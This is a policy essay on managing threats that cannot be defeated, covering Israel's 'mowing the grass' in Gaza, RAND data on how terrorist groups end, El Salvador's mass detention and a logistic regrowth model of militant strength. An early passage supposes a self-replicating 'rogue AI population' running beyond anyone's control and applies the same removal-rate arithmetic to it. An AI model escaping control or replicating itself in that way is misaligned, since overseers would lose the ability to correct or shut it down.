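# Managing Threats Without Defeating Them: Counterterrorism, Organised Crime and Rogue AI

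## What it means to manage a threat instead of defeating it

A managed-threat doctrine is a policy of keeping the harm an adversary does at a tolerable level indefinitely, without expecting to eliminate the adversary. The best-known case is Israel's approach to the armed groups on its borders, which Israeli strategists nicknamed "mowing the grass". The army attacks at intervals to weaken a group and expects to return once the group has recovered. Similar reasoning underlies the long campaign of the United States and its partners against the Islamic State, police efforts to contain illegal drug markets, and persistent engagement, US Cyber Command's doctrine of staying in continuous contact with adversaries in cyberspace rather than waiting to retaliate.

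These policies rest on the same argument, which doesn't depend on the adversary being human. A rogue AI population is a set of AI systems that run outside anyone's control and can increase their own number. If nobody could shut all of them down, governments would have to choose between continuing to try to end the threat and settling for keeping it small, as Israel and the United States have already had to do with militants.

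Six adversaries come up repeatedly in the record. Hamas is the Palestinian Islamist movement that took control of the Gaza Strip in 2007 and has fought several wars with Israel from there. Hezbollah is a Lebanese Shia political party with its own armed force, which Iran funds and equips. Al-Qaeda, the jihadist network that Osama bin Laden founded in the late 1980s, carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 on the United States. The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, ruled a large territory in Iraq and Syria from 2014, and lost the last of it in 2019. Drug cartels, many of the most powerful of them Mexican, are trafficking businesses that use violence to protect their trade from rivals and the state. Ransomware groups break into computer networks, lock or steal data, and demand payment.

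### Defeat and its substitutes

Strictly, defeat means that an adversary stops existing as an organised force or gives up violence for good. Sri Lanka's army defeated the Tamil Tigers in this sense in 2009, when it overran their last territory and killed their leaders. Soldiers often mean something weaker. Under the U.S. Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013), part of a manual replaced by *Tactics* (2023), an enemy is defeated when it has "temporarily or permanently lost the physical means or the will to fight". Even a "destroyed" unit is out of action only until its commanders rebuild it. A general can therefore truthfully announce a defeat that lasts two years, while voters take it to be permanent.

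Degradation reduces what an adversary can do, though the adversary may later rebuild. Israel degraded militant groups when it sent tanks into West Bank cities to destroy explosives laboratories, an example from *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003). A group that still has its chemists and money can build another laboratory.

Suppression is sustained pressure meant to remove a threat's capacity about as fast as it regrows. It has no natural end date, because regrowth begins as soon as the pressure stops. The American military presence in the Levant served this purpose against the Islamic State. According to an article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, General Michael Kurilla, then the head of US Central Command, testified in March 2023 that the group could rebuild its ability to attack the United States within two years of a US withdrawal. The U.S. Army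 uses "suppress" for something much briefer, such as artillery fire that keeps a gun crew's heads down, but the target also recovers when the fire lifts.

Containment means keeping a threat within limits of place, size or type of harm without trying to remove it. Israel's barrier along the West Bank limits where attackers can go, but not what they may be building behind it. In the Army's usage, a contained force can still move within the area it is confined to, and containing an enemy takes less combat power than clearing him out, which is a large part of containment's appeal.

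With deterrence, the adversary may keep all its weapons. The defender persuades it not to act by making it expect to lose more than it gains, as the United States did in the Cold War by threatening massive retaliation. Keohane and Zeckhauser doubt that such threats work well against terrorists, because governments often cannot find them, they may own little worth destroying, and some of them welcome death.

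Harm reduction means judging policy by the damage an activity causes, not by how much of the activity there is. A city that gives clean needles to people who inject drugs counts the programme a success if HIV infections fall, even if drug use does not. In counterterrorism the nearest equivalent is what Keohane and Zeckhauser call amelioration, such as stockpiling antibiotics against an anthrax attack. The stockpile saves lives without reducing the terrorists' capacity.

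Real policies mix these. *Mowing the Grass* (Inbar and Shamir, 2014) describes Israel's doctrine as using force mainly to wear down the enemy's capabilities, which is degradation. There is also a hope that occasional large operations will deter the enemy for a while and bring quiet to the border. When the border goes quiet, an observer cannot easily tell whether the group is unable to attack or choosing not to, and the two kinds of quiet end in different ways.

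### The argument in six premises

The case for managing a threat indefinitely needs all of the following to be true:

1. Defeat is out of reach at acceptable cost.
2. Pressure removes capacity at least as fast as it regrows.
3. Pressure does not leave the adversary more dangerous.
4. The worst attack a suppressed adversary can mount is tolerable.
5. The defender can see the adversary's true state.
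6. The public will bear the remaining harm and the costs for as long as needed.

Advocates of managing threats argue most directly that defeating them is out of reach. Inbar and Shamir treat Israel's conflict as protracted and intractable, so they consider decisive victory by force an impossible political goal. Daniel Byman, a US scholar of terrorism, makes a related case from the American record in *The Good Enough Doctrine* (2021), an essay carried by HSToday. He writes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are far weaker than at their peak but have persisted under tremendous pressure. Meanwhile, the more ambitious American projects of the previous twenty years, such as changing regimes in the Middle East, failed or even backfired.

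Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the US Naval Postgraduate School also studied this mathematically, modelling an insurgency in which intelligence, combat losses, civilian deaths and recruitment all affect one another. They assumed, in the government's favour, that reinforcements arrive steadily, that the government never tires, and that the insurgents recruit only people angered by civilian deaths. Force still could not eradicate the insurgency and could at best contain it at a fixed level, according to INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a summary by the society that published the study. At low levels of violence the stalemate was fragile, and the insurgents could break out of it and eventually win. Large forces and heavy-handed tactics made it stable. The result concerns force alone. Szechtman thought that a government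 with good intelligence might hold on until the insurgents saw that they could not win and accepted a compromise, in which case force would have helped to end the conflict.

The words "at acceptable cost" matter as much as "out of reach", because the acceptable cost can change suddenly while the adversary stays the same. Keohane and Zeckhauser observe that al-Qaeda's capacity was presumably much the same in April 2001 as in October, but the political cost of invading Afghanistan was far lower after the September attacks. A government may therefore be right to manage a threat one year and have no good reason to do so the next.

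Whether pressure keeps pace with regrowth is a question of rates, which the calculation below covers. Whether pressure leaves the adversary more dangerous depends heavily on how the defender applies it. Kydd and Walter's classification of terrorist strategies includes provocation, in which a group attacks in the hope that the government will respond with indiscriminate violence and drive ordinary people to the group's side. A heavy response helps a group using this strategy win that support.

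The claim about the worst attack differs from the others because a single event can falsify it. A defender can recover from a year of bad recruitment figures, but not always from one very large attack. Keohane and Zeckhauser judged that a biological attack could conceivably do ten times the damage of the 11 September 2001 attacks, while probably requiring much less than ten times the capacity. If so, a group that is small by every ordinary measure can still pose an intolerable threat.

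The adversary's true state is hard to observe. The same economists concede that terrorist capabilities are "not neatly tallied in units such as dollars or trained operatives". They include in capacity weapons and money, which an intelligence service can try to count, but also know-how, a foreign state's approval and the sympathy of ordinary people. Future threats are also hard to predict. The Lawfare article criticises the US military's standard risk method, which looks three, seven and fifteen years ahead, on the ground that analysts can rarely forecast terrorist threats beyond two.

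The premise about the public concerns domestic politics. War on the Rocks' *Did Anyone Win the ‘Global War on Terror’?* raises the question of whether people can tolerate some risk of terrorism as they tolerate pandemics and severe weather, or whether political leaders will always fall back on promising to eliminate it. Residual risk, the harm still expected after all the protective measures a society is willing to pay for, is easier to accept in a planning document than to defend the day after an attack to people who had heard that the threat was under control.

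Because the doctrine has no end date, its six premises must hold every year, not only when a government adopts it. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each year that at least one premise failed, the chance that all six held for twenty years would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### The arithmetic of regrowth

Regrowth is the rate at which an adversary replaces lost people, money, weapons or machines. Ecologists have a standard equation for a population that grows towards a limit while someone harvests it, and the same equation shows what it takes for pressure to keep up with regrowth. Let N be the group's strength, counted in members. Let r be its yearly growth rate when it is small, and K its ceiling, the largest membership that its supply of recruits and money can sustain. Let h be the share of members that the defender removes each year by killing, arresting or persuading them to leave.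 Strength then changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

The growth term, rN(1 − N/K), is close to rN while the group is far below its ceiling and falls to zero at the ceiling, where it has run out of people to recruit. The removal term is hN. Strength stops changing when growth per member equals removal per member, that is, when r(1 − N/K) = h. Solving for N gives the level at which the group settles:

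N* = K(1 − h/r)

Above this level the group shrinks because it loses members faster than it replaces them, and below it the group grows back. If h exceeds r, the group loses members faster than it can recruit them at any size, and it dies out. A population of AI agents also dies out if its removal rate exceeds its growth rate, though both rates could be very different from those of a human group.

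A group with a ceiling of 10,000 members and a growth rate of 0.3 a year settles at 10,000 × (1 − 0.2/0.3), or about 3,333 members, when the removal rate is 0.2. When the removal rate is 0.1, it settles at about 6,667.

| Share removed each year (h) | Strength at which the group settles | Members removed each year at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6,667 | 667 |
| 0.2 | 3,333 | 667 |
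| 0.25 | 1,667 | 417 |
| 0.4 | 0 (dies out) | 0 |

The right-hand column shows why counts of kills and arrests can mislead. A defender who removes 667 members a year may face a group of 3,333 or one twice that size, and he cannot tell which from the count alone. As pressure rises further, the count falls because there are fewer people left to catch, but it would also fall if he stopped looking.

Even when the removal rate h exceeds the growth rate r, eliminating a group can take decades. With r at 0.3 and h at 0.4, a group that starts at its ceiling of 10,000 still has about 100 members after 32 years. If the defender instead holds the group at 3,333 and then stops, it grows back to 6,667 in a little under five years. Few governments can promise to keep up any policy for three decades. The gap between a removal rate that holds a group down and one that eliminates it within a political lifetime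 is therefore wider than the condition h > r suggests.

Israel's doctrine relies more on occasional operations than on steady pressure, and the arithmetic for these is simpler. Far below its ceiling, a group with a continuous growth rate of 30% a year doubles in about 2.3 years (ln 2 / 0.3). If each operation halves the group, the defender must strike about every 2.3 years to keep it from growing over the long run. An operation that removes three quarters of the group lets the defender wait twice as long, about 4.6 years. If the defender halves the group but waits five years between operations, the group is more than twice as strong at the end of each cycle as at the end of the previous one, until its growth slows near the ceiling.

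Keohane and Zeckhauser studied whether a defender should prefer steady pressure or periodic major operations, treating terrorist capacity as a stock, like accumulated pollution. In their model the stock rises at a constant average rate, with random fluctuations, rather than in proportion to its size as in the equation above. The government can slow the inflow, for example by intercepting weapons and money, but each further step costs more than the last. It can also mount a major operation that cuts the stock to a low level. The cost of such an operation hardly depends on the size of the stock, because most of the expense of an invasion lies in mobilising for it.

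With those costs, the cheapest policy combines steady abatement with a large operation whenever the group's capacity reaches a trigger level. In one simulation, which uses admittedly arbitrary numbers, the government waits until capacity reaches about 500 units and then cuts it to 250. The balance between the two tools depends on how fast capacity grows. When growth is slow, abatement can hold capacity around a steady level and large operations are rare. When growth is three times as fast, the best policy consists almost entirely of periodic operations. In this model, then, a government cannot hold a fast-growing group at a fixed, acceptable level of threat, because capacity and expected harm both rise until the next operation.

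### Two things the equation leaves out

The harm a group is expected to cause may not be proportional to its strength. Keohane and Zeckhauser assume that expected losses rise faster than capacity. They point to al-Qaeda, whose resources may have grown substantially between its bombing of two US embassies in East Africa in 1998 and the attacks of September 2001, but whose destructiveness grew far more. If harm rises with the square of strength, halving a group from 6,667 members to 3,333 removes three quarters of the expected harm, which favours suppression. But harm can also fall by less than membership does, since a few dozen people with a rare skill may matter more to a group than thousands of recruits, and the equation counts all members alike. Defenders can also lower the harm without reducing a group's strength, by searching luggage or vaccinating health workers, although Keohane and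 Zeckhauser warn that terrorists may respond by choosing another weapon or target.

The growth rate r may also depend on the removal rate h, although the equation treats them as independent. Suppose that every 0.1 added to h raises r by 0.05, because raids and air strikes anger people who then join. At h = 0.2 the growth rate is now 0.4, and the group settles at 5,000 members instead of 3,333. To make it die out, the defender must raise h above 0.6, twice the earlier requirement. If every 0.1 added to h raises r by a full 0.1, no removal rate can end the group, because r always stays above h. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the study by Kress and Szechtman, where poor intelligence leads to badly aimed strikes, civilian deaths and new recruits.

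Pressure might also lower r. Fear of arrest can put off recruits, and seizing funds can leave a group unable to pay them. The temporary deterrence that Inbar and Shamir hope for from large operations would appear in the equation as a period of slower growth. Which effect is larger is an empirical question for each campaign, and the answer can change as the campaign's methods change.

### When the group can see the mower coming

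These calculations assume that the group grows at whatever rate conditions allow. But a real organisation can foresee the next operation against it, so why would it build anything it expects to lose? The political scientist Michael Gibilisco starts from this puzzle in *Mowing the grass* (2023), which models a government and a terrorist group as players in a game without a final round. The group decides whether to build capacity, which carries over from one period to the next, and the government decides whether to attack.

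If the government were certain to strike whenever the group armed, the group would have no reason to arm. But if the group never armed, the government would have no reason to pay for strikes, and once the strikes stopped, arming would become worthwhile again. Both sides in Gibilisco's model therefore have reason to be unpredictable, as a tax office and a tax evader do, and cycles of build-up and attack follow. The model produces these cycles without assuming that either side wants revenge, is punishing the other for past conduct, or is badly informed. Earlier explanations often relied on one of these assumptions.

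How fast a group rebuilds is then partly its own decision, based on what it expects the government to do. The fact that a group has rebuilt after every operation does not show that it would rebuild at the same speed under a different policy.

Gibilisco then fitted the model to data on rockets fired from Gaza and used it to estimate what would happen if the incentives changed. The results, which he calls a peace-making dilemma, are discouraging for outsiders who want to help. Changing the government's incentives would have comparatively little long-run effect on the conflict. Changing the group's incentives to acquire capacity would have a larger effect, but an unwelcome one, because either the group would more often have high capacity and use it, or the government would attack more often.

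The case for the dilemma is only as strong as the data behind it. A model fitted to a single conflict reflects the patterns of that conflict, and the data cannot show how the two sides would respond to a kind of incentive that neither has faced. Rocket fire is also only one form of capacity. A group can build others that would not show up in a count of launches, as Hamas did before it sent fighters across the border fence on 7 October 2023.

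## How militant and criminal groups have ended

Armed groups do end, and some that looked permanent have collapsed within a few years, although the managed-threat argument starts from the claim that they cannot be defeated at acceptable cost. Jones and Libicki (2008), of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, tried to count the endings in *How Terrorist Groups End*. They traced 648 groups that used terrorism between 1968 and 2006.

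### What became of 648 groups

Jones and Libicki dated a group's end to the earliest evidence that it no longer existed or had stopped using terrorism, and gave each ending one primary cause. "Policing" means that police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members, and "military force" means that an army did so. "Politics" covers groups that signed peace agreements and groups that simply turned to lawful protest. "Victory" means that a group's aims came about, whether or not its violence contributed. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. The percentages exclude groups that splintered, because their members carried on under other names.

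| Outcome by 2006 | Groups | Share of the 268 groups whose terrorism ended |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | – |
| Splintered | 136 | – |
| Politics | 114 | 43% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% |

Police and soldiers together ended 127 of the 268 groups, nearly half, and another 114 gave up violence for politics. Defeat in the strict sense is common. But nearly two thirds of all the groups had fewer than 100 members, and governments rarely need a doctrine for managing a group that small indefinitely.

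Large groups are much harder to defeat. Policing worked well against groups of fewer than 1,000 members but almost never against larger ones. Military force ended roughly 10% of groups with more than 1,000 members. The biggest groups achieved their aims more than a quarter of the time, and many of the rest entered politics.

Jones and Libicki separately examined 84 groups that had fought insurgencies, meaning wars to overthrow a government or secede from it in which more than 1,000 people died. Half of these groups were still active. Of those that had ended, nearly half had negotiated a settlement, a quarter had won, and about 19% had lost to an army. Another chapter of the same study puts the last figure at 25%. Only about 42 groups had ended, so the two figures differ by just two or three groups, and neither is very reliable.

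Religious groups lasted longer than most. Only 32% of them had ended, against 62% of all groups, and the gap remained among groups founded in the same period. Of the 45 religious groups that ended, 26 splintered, policing ended 13, military force ended three, three turned to politics, and none won. These figures are the strongest statistical support for managing groups like al-Qaeda, whose aims leave a government little to negotiate over.

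The database behind the study recorded only international attacks until 1998, so it probably missed some earlier groups that operated only at home. The study also stops in 2006, when the Tamil Tigers were still fighting. They were destroyed three years later, so a group's survival to the end of the study doesn't show that it couldn't be defeated.

Giving each group a single cause of death is a further simplification. The strategist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who examined nearly 500 groups for her book *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), criticised the practice in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. Her target was a different count, but the objection applies to RAND's as well. She describes six ways in which campaigns end, and the same group can follow several of them:

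- Decapitation: the state kills or captures the leader.
- Negotiation: talks bring the group some of its aims and draw it away from violence.
- Success: the group achieves what it set out to do, as about 5% of her groups had.
- Failure: the group collapses from within or loses public support.
- Repression: the state crushes it with military force or police coercion.
- Reorientation: the group turns to crime, insurgency or conventional war.

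Reorientation is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a group has ended, because a group may stop terrorism but keep using its people and weapons for something else.

### The Tamil Tigers and the Provisional IRA

The Tamil Tigers fought from the early 1980s for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. They ran courts and a police force, collected taxes, and had a small navy and a few light aircraft. Norway brokered a ceasefire in 2002, but it gradually broke down. In 2004 their eastern commander defected with many fighters, which deprived the Tigers of recruits and gave the government valuable intelligence.

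The government that took office in 2005 greatly enlarged the army and attacked on several fronts at once. Its navy sank the ships that carried the Tigers' arms. In January 2009 the army took Kilinochchi, the Tigers' administrative capital, and by May it had trapped the remaining fighters on a narrow strip of coast, where it killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran.

The army raised the removal rate in the regrowth equation. It also lowered the ceiling on the Tigers' strength and slowed their growth by taking the land from which they drew recruits and taxes. By the end, the army controlled most of the angry civilians who supply recruits in Kress and Szechtman's model.

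The Tigers stopped civilians from leaving the shrinking battlefield, and the army shelled areas that it had declared safe. A panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the final phase. The government rejected the panel's findings. After the war, the authorities held nearly 300,000 displaced people in closed camps.

The Provisional IRA fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a new system of government there and dealt with constitutional change, disarmament, policing and the release of paramilitary prisoners. The IRA formally ended its campaign in 2005 without having achieved a united Ireland. This meets the definition of defeat because the group gave up violence for good, although its political allies entered government.

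Jones and Libicki class the IRA as a group that ended through politics, while Cronin's article in CTC Sentinel lists it among the groups that fit several of her patterns. The two accounts are compatible, because police pressure can make terrorism too dangerous and unproductive to continue even when the state cannot catch everyone, and negotiation then offers a way out. British ministers had earlier spoken of holding the violence to an acceptable level, and the years of doing so were followed by a settlement.

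Negotiated endings are slow and fairly rare. According to Cronin, only about 18% of groups ever negotiate. Groups that negotiate last 20 to 25 years on average, compared with about eight years for all groups, partly because a group must survive long enough to reach talks. About one negotiation in ten fails outright. More often, talks drag on without a resolution while violence falls, which is much like a managed threat.

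Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow aims were more likely to end through politics. A government can share power or rewrite a constitution, but no single government could grant al-Qaeda a caliphate across the Middle East.

### El Salvador's mass detention

The RAND count covers only groups with political aims, so it leaves out gangs that use violence for profit. El Salvador has tried to eliminate two of them, MS-13 and Barrio 18, which made their money from extortion and killed people who refused to pay. President Nayib Bukele has said gangs controlled 80% of the country, according to Estado de Minas' *Homicídios em El Salvador caem para seu nível mais baixo, segundo governo* (2026).

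After a weekend of more than 80 killings in March 2022, El Salvador's legislature declared a state of exception that suspended the right to a legal defence, the 72-hour limit on administrative detention and the privacy of communications. In the early months, police and soldiers detained hundreds of people a day.

Homicides in El Salvador fell from 6,656 in 2015 to 2,398 in 2019, 496 in 2022 and 82 in 2025, according to Infobae's *El Salvador experimenta descenso sostenido en homicidios durante la última década* (2026). The rate fell from 106 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 1.3 in 2025. The attorney general's office had counted 49 homicides in 2026 by mid-October, according to Vasquez's *El Salvador's Bukele Claims Nation on Path to Becoming 'Safest'* (2026).

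The state of exception cannot explain all of this. The count fell by 64% between 2015 and 2019, three years before the emergency began. Some of the later fall may also have come from a deal between the government and the gangs. Orinoco Tribune's *El Salvador* (2026), a partisan article from the Venezuelan-backed broadcaster Telesur, attributes the killings of March 2022 to the collapse of such a deal. In December 2021, the US Treasury had alleged secret negotiations when it sanctioned two Salvadoran officials. Bukele has denied making any deal with the gangs.

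The government has also changed how it counts homicides. According to Swissinfo's *El Salvador reduce en un 28 % los homicidios con 82 casos* (2026), the official total omits alleged gang members killed in clashes with police, skeletal remains, and suspected criminals killed by citizens. Earlier governments included all three. Salvadoran institutions also keep data on violence secret or refuse access to it. The omitted deaths would have to number in the thousands each year to cancel the fall since 2015, so a very large decline is almost certainly real. But the omissions could distort the much smaller fall from 114 homicides in 2024 to 82 in 2025.

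By November 2026, El Salvador had detained 93,694 people and convicted more than 12,500, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). The government had released about 8,000 as innocent by the start of that year. If it has released few others since, roughly 73,000 are in custody without a conviction. Vanguardia's *A cuatro años de estado de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) puts the total prison population at more than 107,000, about one resident in 60.

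Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, counted 584 deaths in custody by early November, according to Diario Co Latino's *Ingrid Escobar denuncia "deriva autoritaria" y aumento a 584 muertes en cárceles* (2026). That is more than the 399 homicides officially recorded from the start of 2023 to mid-October 2026. Mateos's *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that Amnesty International's July count was 470 and that the organisation alleged crimes against humanity.

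The legal aid group says that 94% of the dead had no gang profile and that the true number of deaths could exceed 2,000. It relies on relatives' accounts because the official records are secret (El Nuevo Día, *Se elevan a 512 las muertes en cárceles salvadoreñas*, 2026). In a January report, it attributed about 32% of the deaths to violence and a similar share to lack of medical care. The government has repeatedly denied torture and deaths in its prisons. Outsiders cannot establish the exact number unless the state opens its records.

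### What made these groups beatable

The Tigers and the Salvadoran gangs both depended on places that the state could retake. When an army captures a town or occupies a neighbourhood, the group that controlled it loses the taxes or extortion money it collected there. Holding territory does not make a group easy to eliminate, though. The Islamic State carried on underground after losing the last of its territory.

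The state also has to know whom to arrest. Tattoos made many Salvadoran gang members recognisable, and neighbours often knew who collected the extortion money. Jones and Libicki describe a similar advantage in Iraq's Anbar province in 2006 and 2007, where tribal leaders turned against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and sent their young men to join the police. Many recruits were former insurgents who knew al-Qaeda members personally. By March 2007 they had largely driven the group out of Ramadi, and US deaths in the province fell from about 30 a month to three in June. But the success was local, and the organisation later became the Islamic State.

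El Salvador avoided having to identify gang members accurately by accepting that it would detain many innocent people. By the government's own figures, nearly one in eleven of the people it had detained by the start of 2026 was innocent. A state that limits itself to arrests it can justify in court has to find gang members one at a time, which takes much longer and gives the gangs time to recruit.

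Both states had fought these enemies for years without winning. They won, or appeared to, when they became willing to do far more harm to people who were not their enemies. For such groups, "cannot be defeated" meant "cannot be defeated by means we accept". A government may have excellent reasons to rule out shelling trapped civilians or jailing tens of thousands of people without trial. But it should then present managing the threat as a moral and legal choice, because calling it a necessity hides the alternative from the public that has to live with the remaining violence.

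Repression doesn't reliably end militant groups. Cronin notes in CTC Sentinel that it is harder to name states that have not used repression against terrorism than states that have. Yet armies ended only 20 of the 268 groups in the RAND count. Repression can win sympathy for a group, as the British army's shooting of unarmed protesters on Bloody Sunday in 1972 did for Irish republicans. It is most likely to fail against a group with hidden members, wide support and a refuge abroad, so the claim that such a group cannot be defeated can be literally true.

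### Whether the victories last

Critics argue that such victories move the violence elsewhere or last only as long as the repression. Cronin cites Russia's war against Chechen militants, which pushed violence into neighbouring Ingushetia and Dagestan. She also argues that fighting the Tupamaros, a left-wing guerrilla group, strained Uruguay's democracy. The army had defeated the group by 1972 with mass arrests and disappearances, then took power the following year and ruled until 1985.

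El Salvador's government supplies evidence for the critics. In November 2026 the legislature extended the state of exception for the 57th time, until 26 December, according to Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). Ministers justified the extension by saying that gang members abroad still try to send orders home, extortion and small-scale drug dealing continue, and gangs are trying to recruit minors. In Canal 12's *Análisis de prórroga al régimen de excepción* (2026), a criminologist warned that gang members' children, who now avoid tattoos, could revive local cells.

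Those warnings come from a government that gains extraordinary powers by issuing them, so they are weak evidence of how strong the gangs remain. The authorities detained 6,584 alleged gang members in 2025 and about 2,850 in most of 2026. Arrests could have fallen because the gangs are nearly gone or because they have learned to hide.

Detention also differs from the permanent removal that the regrowth equation assumes, because the government still has to manage an enemy it describes as defeated. If it releases 73,000 unconvicted people, some may rebuild the gangs, and others may have joined the gangs in prison. If it never releases them, it must pay to hold them for decades and accept that many are innocent.

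Sri Lanka has gone further than El Salvador towards showing that its victory can last without a state of emergency. It let its emergency lapse in 2011, whereas El Salvador has not yet lifted its own for even a month. Sri Lanka did keep a heavy military presence in the north and a counterterrorism law that permits long detention without charge. The Tigers have not returned as a fighting force, although many Tamil political grievances remain unresolved.

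## Israel's "mowing the grass" and the attack of 7 October 2023

Israel managed Hamas as a permanent threat from 2007 to 2023. The strategists who defended this policy published their reasoning while it was in force, so readers can compare the strategists' expectations with what happened.

### The doctrine as its authors stated it

Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, of the Begin-Sadat Center for Strategic Studies (BESA) at Israel's Bar-Ilan University, published their article on the doctrine online in 2013 and in print in 2014. They based their account on four campaigns: Israel's 2002 offensive in West Bank cities, its 2006 war against Hezbollah, and its Gaza operations of 2008–09 and 2012. In the cycle they describe, Israel responds to attacks with much restraint, then mounts a large operation to destroy weapons and gain some quiet, and repeats the sequence when the quiet ends.

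Inbar and Shamir defended this approach during the 2014 war, in the BESA Center's *Mowing the Grass in Gaza*. Hamas had fired more than 1,500 missiles in ten days, and politicians on the Israeli right wanted to end its rule. Inbar and Shamir thought that outsiders could not remove a movement so well rooted in Palestinian society, and that if Israel did bring Hamas down, it would have to govern Gaza itself or leave it to more radical groups or to chaos. They also dismissed the Israeli left's hopes for a political settlement, because in their view Hamas accepted ceasefires reluctantly and rejected peace on religious grounds.

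The remaining option was to buy time, which they called a legitimate goal. They wanted the army to destroy things that were hard and expensive to rebuild, and they expected Hamas's diplomatic isolation to slow the rebuilding. In the regrowth equation, Israel would remove capacity in bursts while isolation kept the growth rate low. They considered Israel's missile defences its greatest achievement of the war so far, because most Israelis could carry on fairly normally under fire. The remaining harm therefore looked tolerable, as long as Hamas had no means of attack worse than rockets.

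### Cumulative deterrence and the Dahiya doctrine

Major General Doron Almog, who led Israel's Southern Command in the early 2000s, had a more hopeful theory called cumulative deterrence. He presented it at the Belfer Center's Harvard seminar *Cumulative Deterrence and Its Application* and in an article for the US Army journal *Parameters*. He argued that Israeli successes add up over decades, and that the enemy gradually learns it cannot win, moderates its aims and negotiates, as Egypt did before making peace with Israel in 1979. *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (Kirchofer, 2017) also treats cumulative deterrence as a way to manage a conflict and perhaps encourage a more permanent political solution.

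Inbar and Shamir expected no such progress. They thought the struggle would last as long as Hamas kept its ideology, so even successful operations would have to be followed by others. Other writers blur this difference. Reiff, for example, described mowing in a 2018 London School of Economics blog post as a strategy that would eventually drain enemy fighters' motivation until their movement died out, which is much closer to Almog's view.

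The Dahiya doctrine concerns the choice of targets. It is named after a district of Beirut, the site of Hezbollah's headquarters, that Israel bombed heavily in 2006. In October 2008 General Gadi Eisenkot, who commanded Israel's northern front, said that the army would do the same to any village from which it came under fire. The same month, the retired colonel Gabriel Siboni gave a rationale in *Disproportionate Force*. He wanted to keep Israel out of a war of attrition in the north like the one on the Gaza border, and proposed a disproportionate strike at the enemy's weak points. According to a summary in Daily Alert, the targets in Lebanon would include economic interests and centres of civilian power.

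Mowing the grass is meant to destroy rockets and tunnels. The Dahiya doctrine, as Siboni describes it, is also meant to leave the enemy's leaders and backers facing years of expensive reconstruction, in the hope that they will not risk another war. Israel did both in Gaza, so many writers treat the doctrine as part of mowing.

### Seven operations in Gaza

Israel carried out seven operations in Gaza between December 2008 and May 2023, four against Hamas and three against Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Iran backs.

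| Operation | Main opponent | Length in days | Palestinians killed | Killed on the Israeli side | Rockets and mortars fired at Israel | Months until the next operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2008–Jan 2009 | Hamas | 23 | about 1,390 | 13 | about 750 | 46 |
| Nov 2012 | Hamas | 8 | about 170 | 6 | about 1,500 | 20 |
| Jul–Aug 2014 | Hamas | 50 | about 2,250 | 73 | about 4,500 | 63 |
| Nov 2019 | Islamic Jihad | 3 | about 35 | 0 | about 450 | 18 |
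| May 2021 | Hamas | 11 | about 260 | 13 | about 4,400 | 14 |
| Aug 2022 | Islamic Jihad | 3 | 49 | 0 | about 1,100 | 9 |
| May 2023 | Islamic Jihad | 5 | about 33 | 2 | about 1,500 | 5 (to 7 October) |

The figures for Palestinian deaths come from UN agencies and B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, and the rocket figures come mostly from the Israeli army. Other counts differ somewhat, especially for 2008–09 and 2014.

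The last column shows the time between operations, and violence continued during those intervals. In May 2019, for example, militants fired nearly 700 rockets in two days and killed four people in Israel, but neither side let the fighting grow into a longer campaign. The previous year, Israeli soldiers had fired on protesters at the Gaza fence. Reiff reported around 40 Palestinians dead and some 5,000 injured after six weeks of protests.

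When the operations against Islamic Jihad are included, the intervals shorten steadily after 2014, as they would if mowing were losing its effect. But Israel's wars with Hamas were 46 months apart, then 20 months, then more than six years. More than two years had passed since the May 2021 war when Hamas attacked. An Israeli officer looking only at Hamas in the summer of 2023 could reasonably have thought that the policy was working.

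Rocket fire, however, grew heavier, from about 33 rockets and mortars a day in the war of 2008–09 to about 400 a day in 2021. The rockets' range also grew, from southern Israel in the first war to Tel Aviv and Jerusalem by 2012. As the May 2021 operation continued, Crisis Group's *From Gaza to peace with Palestinians, Israel has no long-term strategy* (2021) observed that Israeli leaders implicitly took the next war for granted and now seemed unable to achieve even long periods of quiet.

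### What Hamas built between the rounds

Rockets were the most visible part of a much larger build-up. Hamas spent 15 years digging several hundred kilometres of combat tunnels, according to the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), an Israeli think tank. Vandenbroeck notes that Hamas also acquired drones and larger warheads. Its elite force, the Nukhba, trained to storm Israeli bases and villages, sometimes in mock-ups within view of Israeli cameras.

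An early 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traces Hamas's resources to several sources. Qatar supplied economic support, and Iran supplied equipment, training, intelligence and advice. Smugglers brought weapons parts, machinery and money through Egypt, with Egyptian collusion. Hamas also diverted resources from Gaza's impoverished population. Israel offered jobs to Gazan workers and let Qatari money and goods into Gaza, hoping this would give Hamas something to lose. Kobi Michael, an Israeli researcher whom Bergen (2023) interviewed nine days after the attack, called these arrangements for reconstruction and prosperity an "umbrella" for Hamas's military rebuilding.

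In the summer of 2023, the retired Israeli brigadier general Yossi Kuperwasser argued in Middle East Quarterly, the journal of the Middle East Forum, that each round of fighting badly damaged Hamas's infrastructure but failed to stop it from rapidly rearming with better weapons. He wanted Israel to disarm Hamas, stop it from rearming, and leave it just strong enough to govern Gaza. Pipes, in *Is Disarming Hamas Israel’s Best Policy*, called this an illusion and thought it could make Hamas more dangerous. Neither was arguing about the border fence, where the policy failed a few months later.

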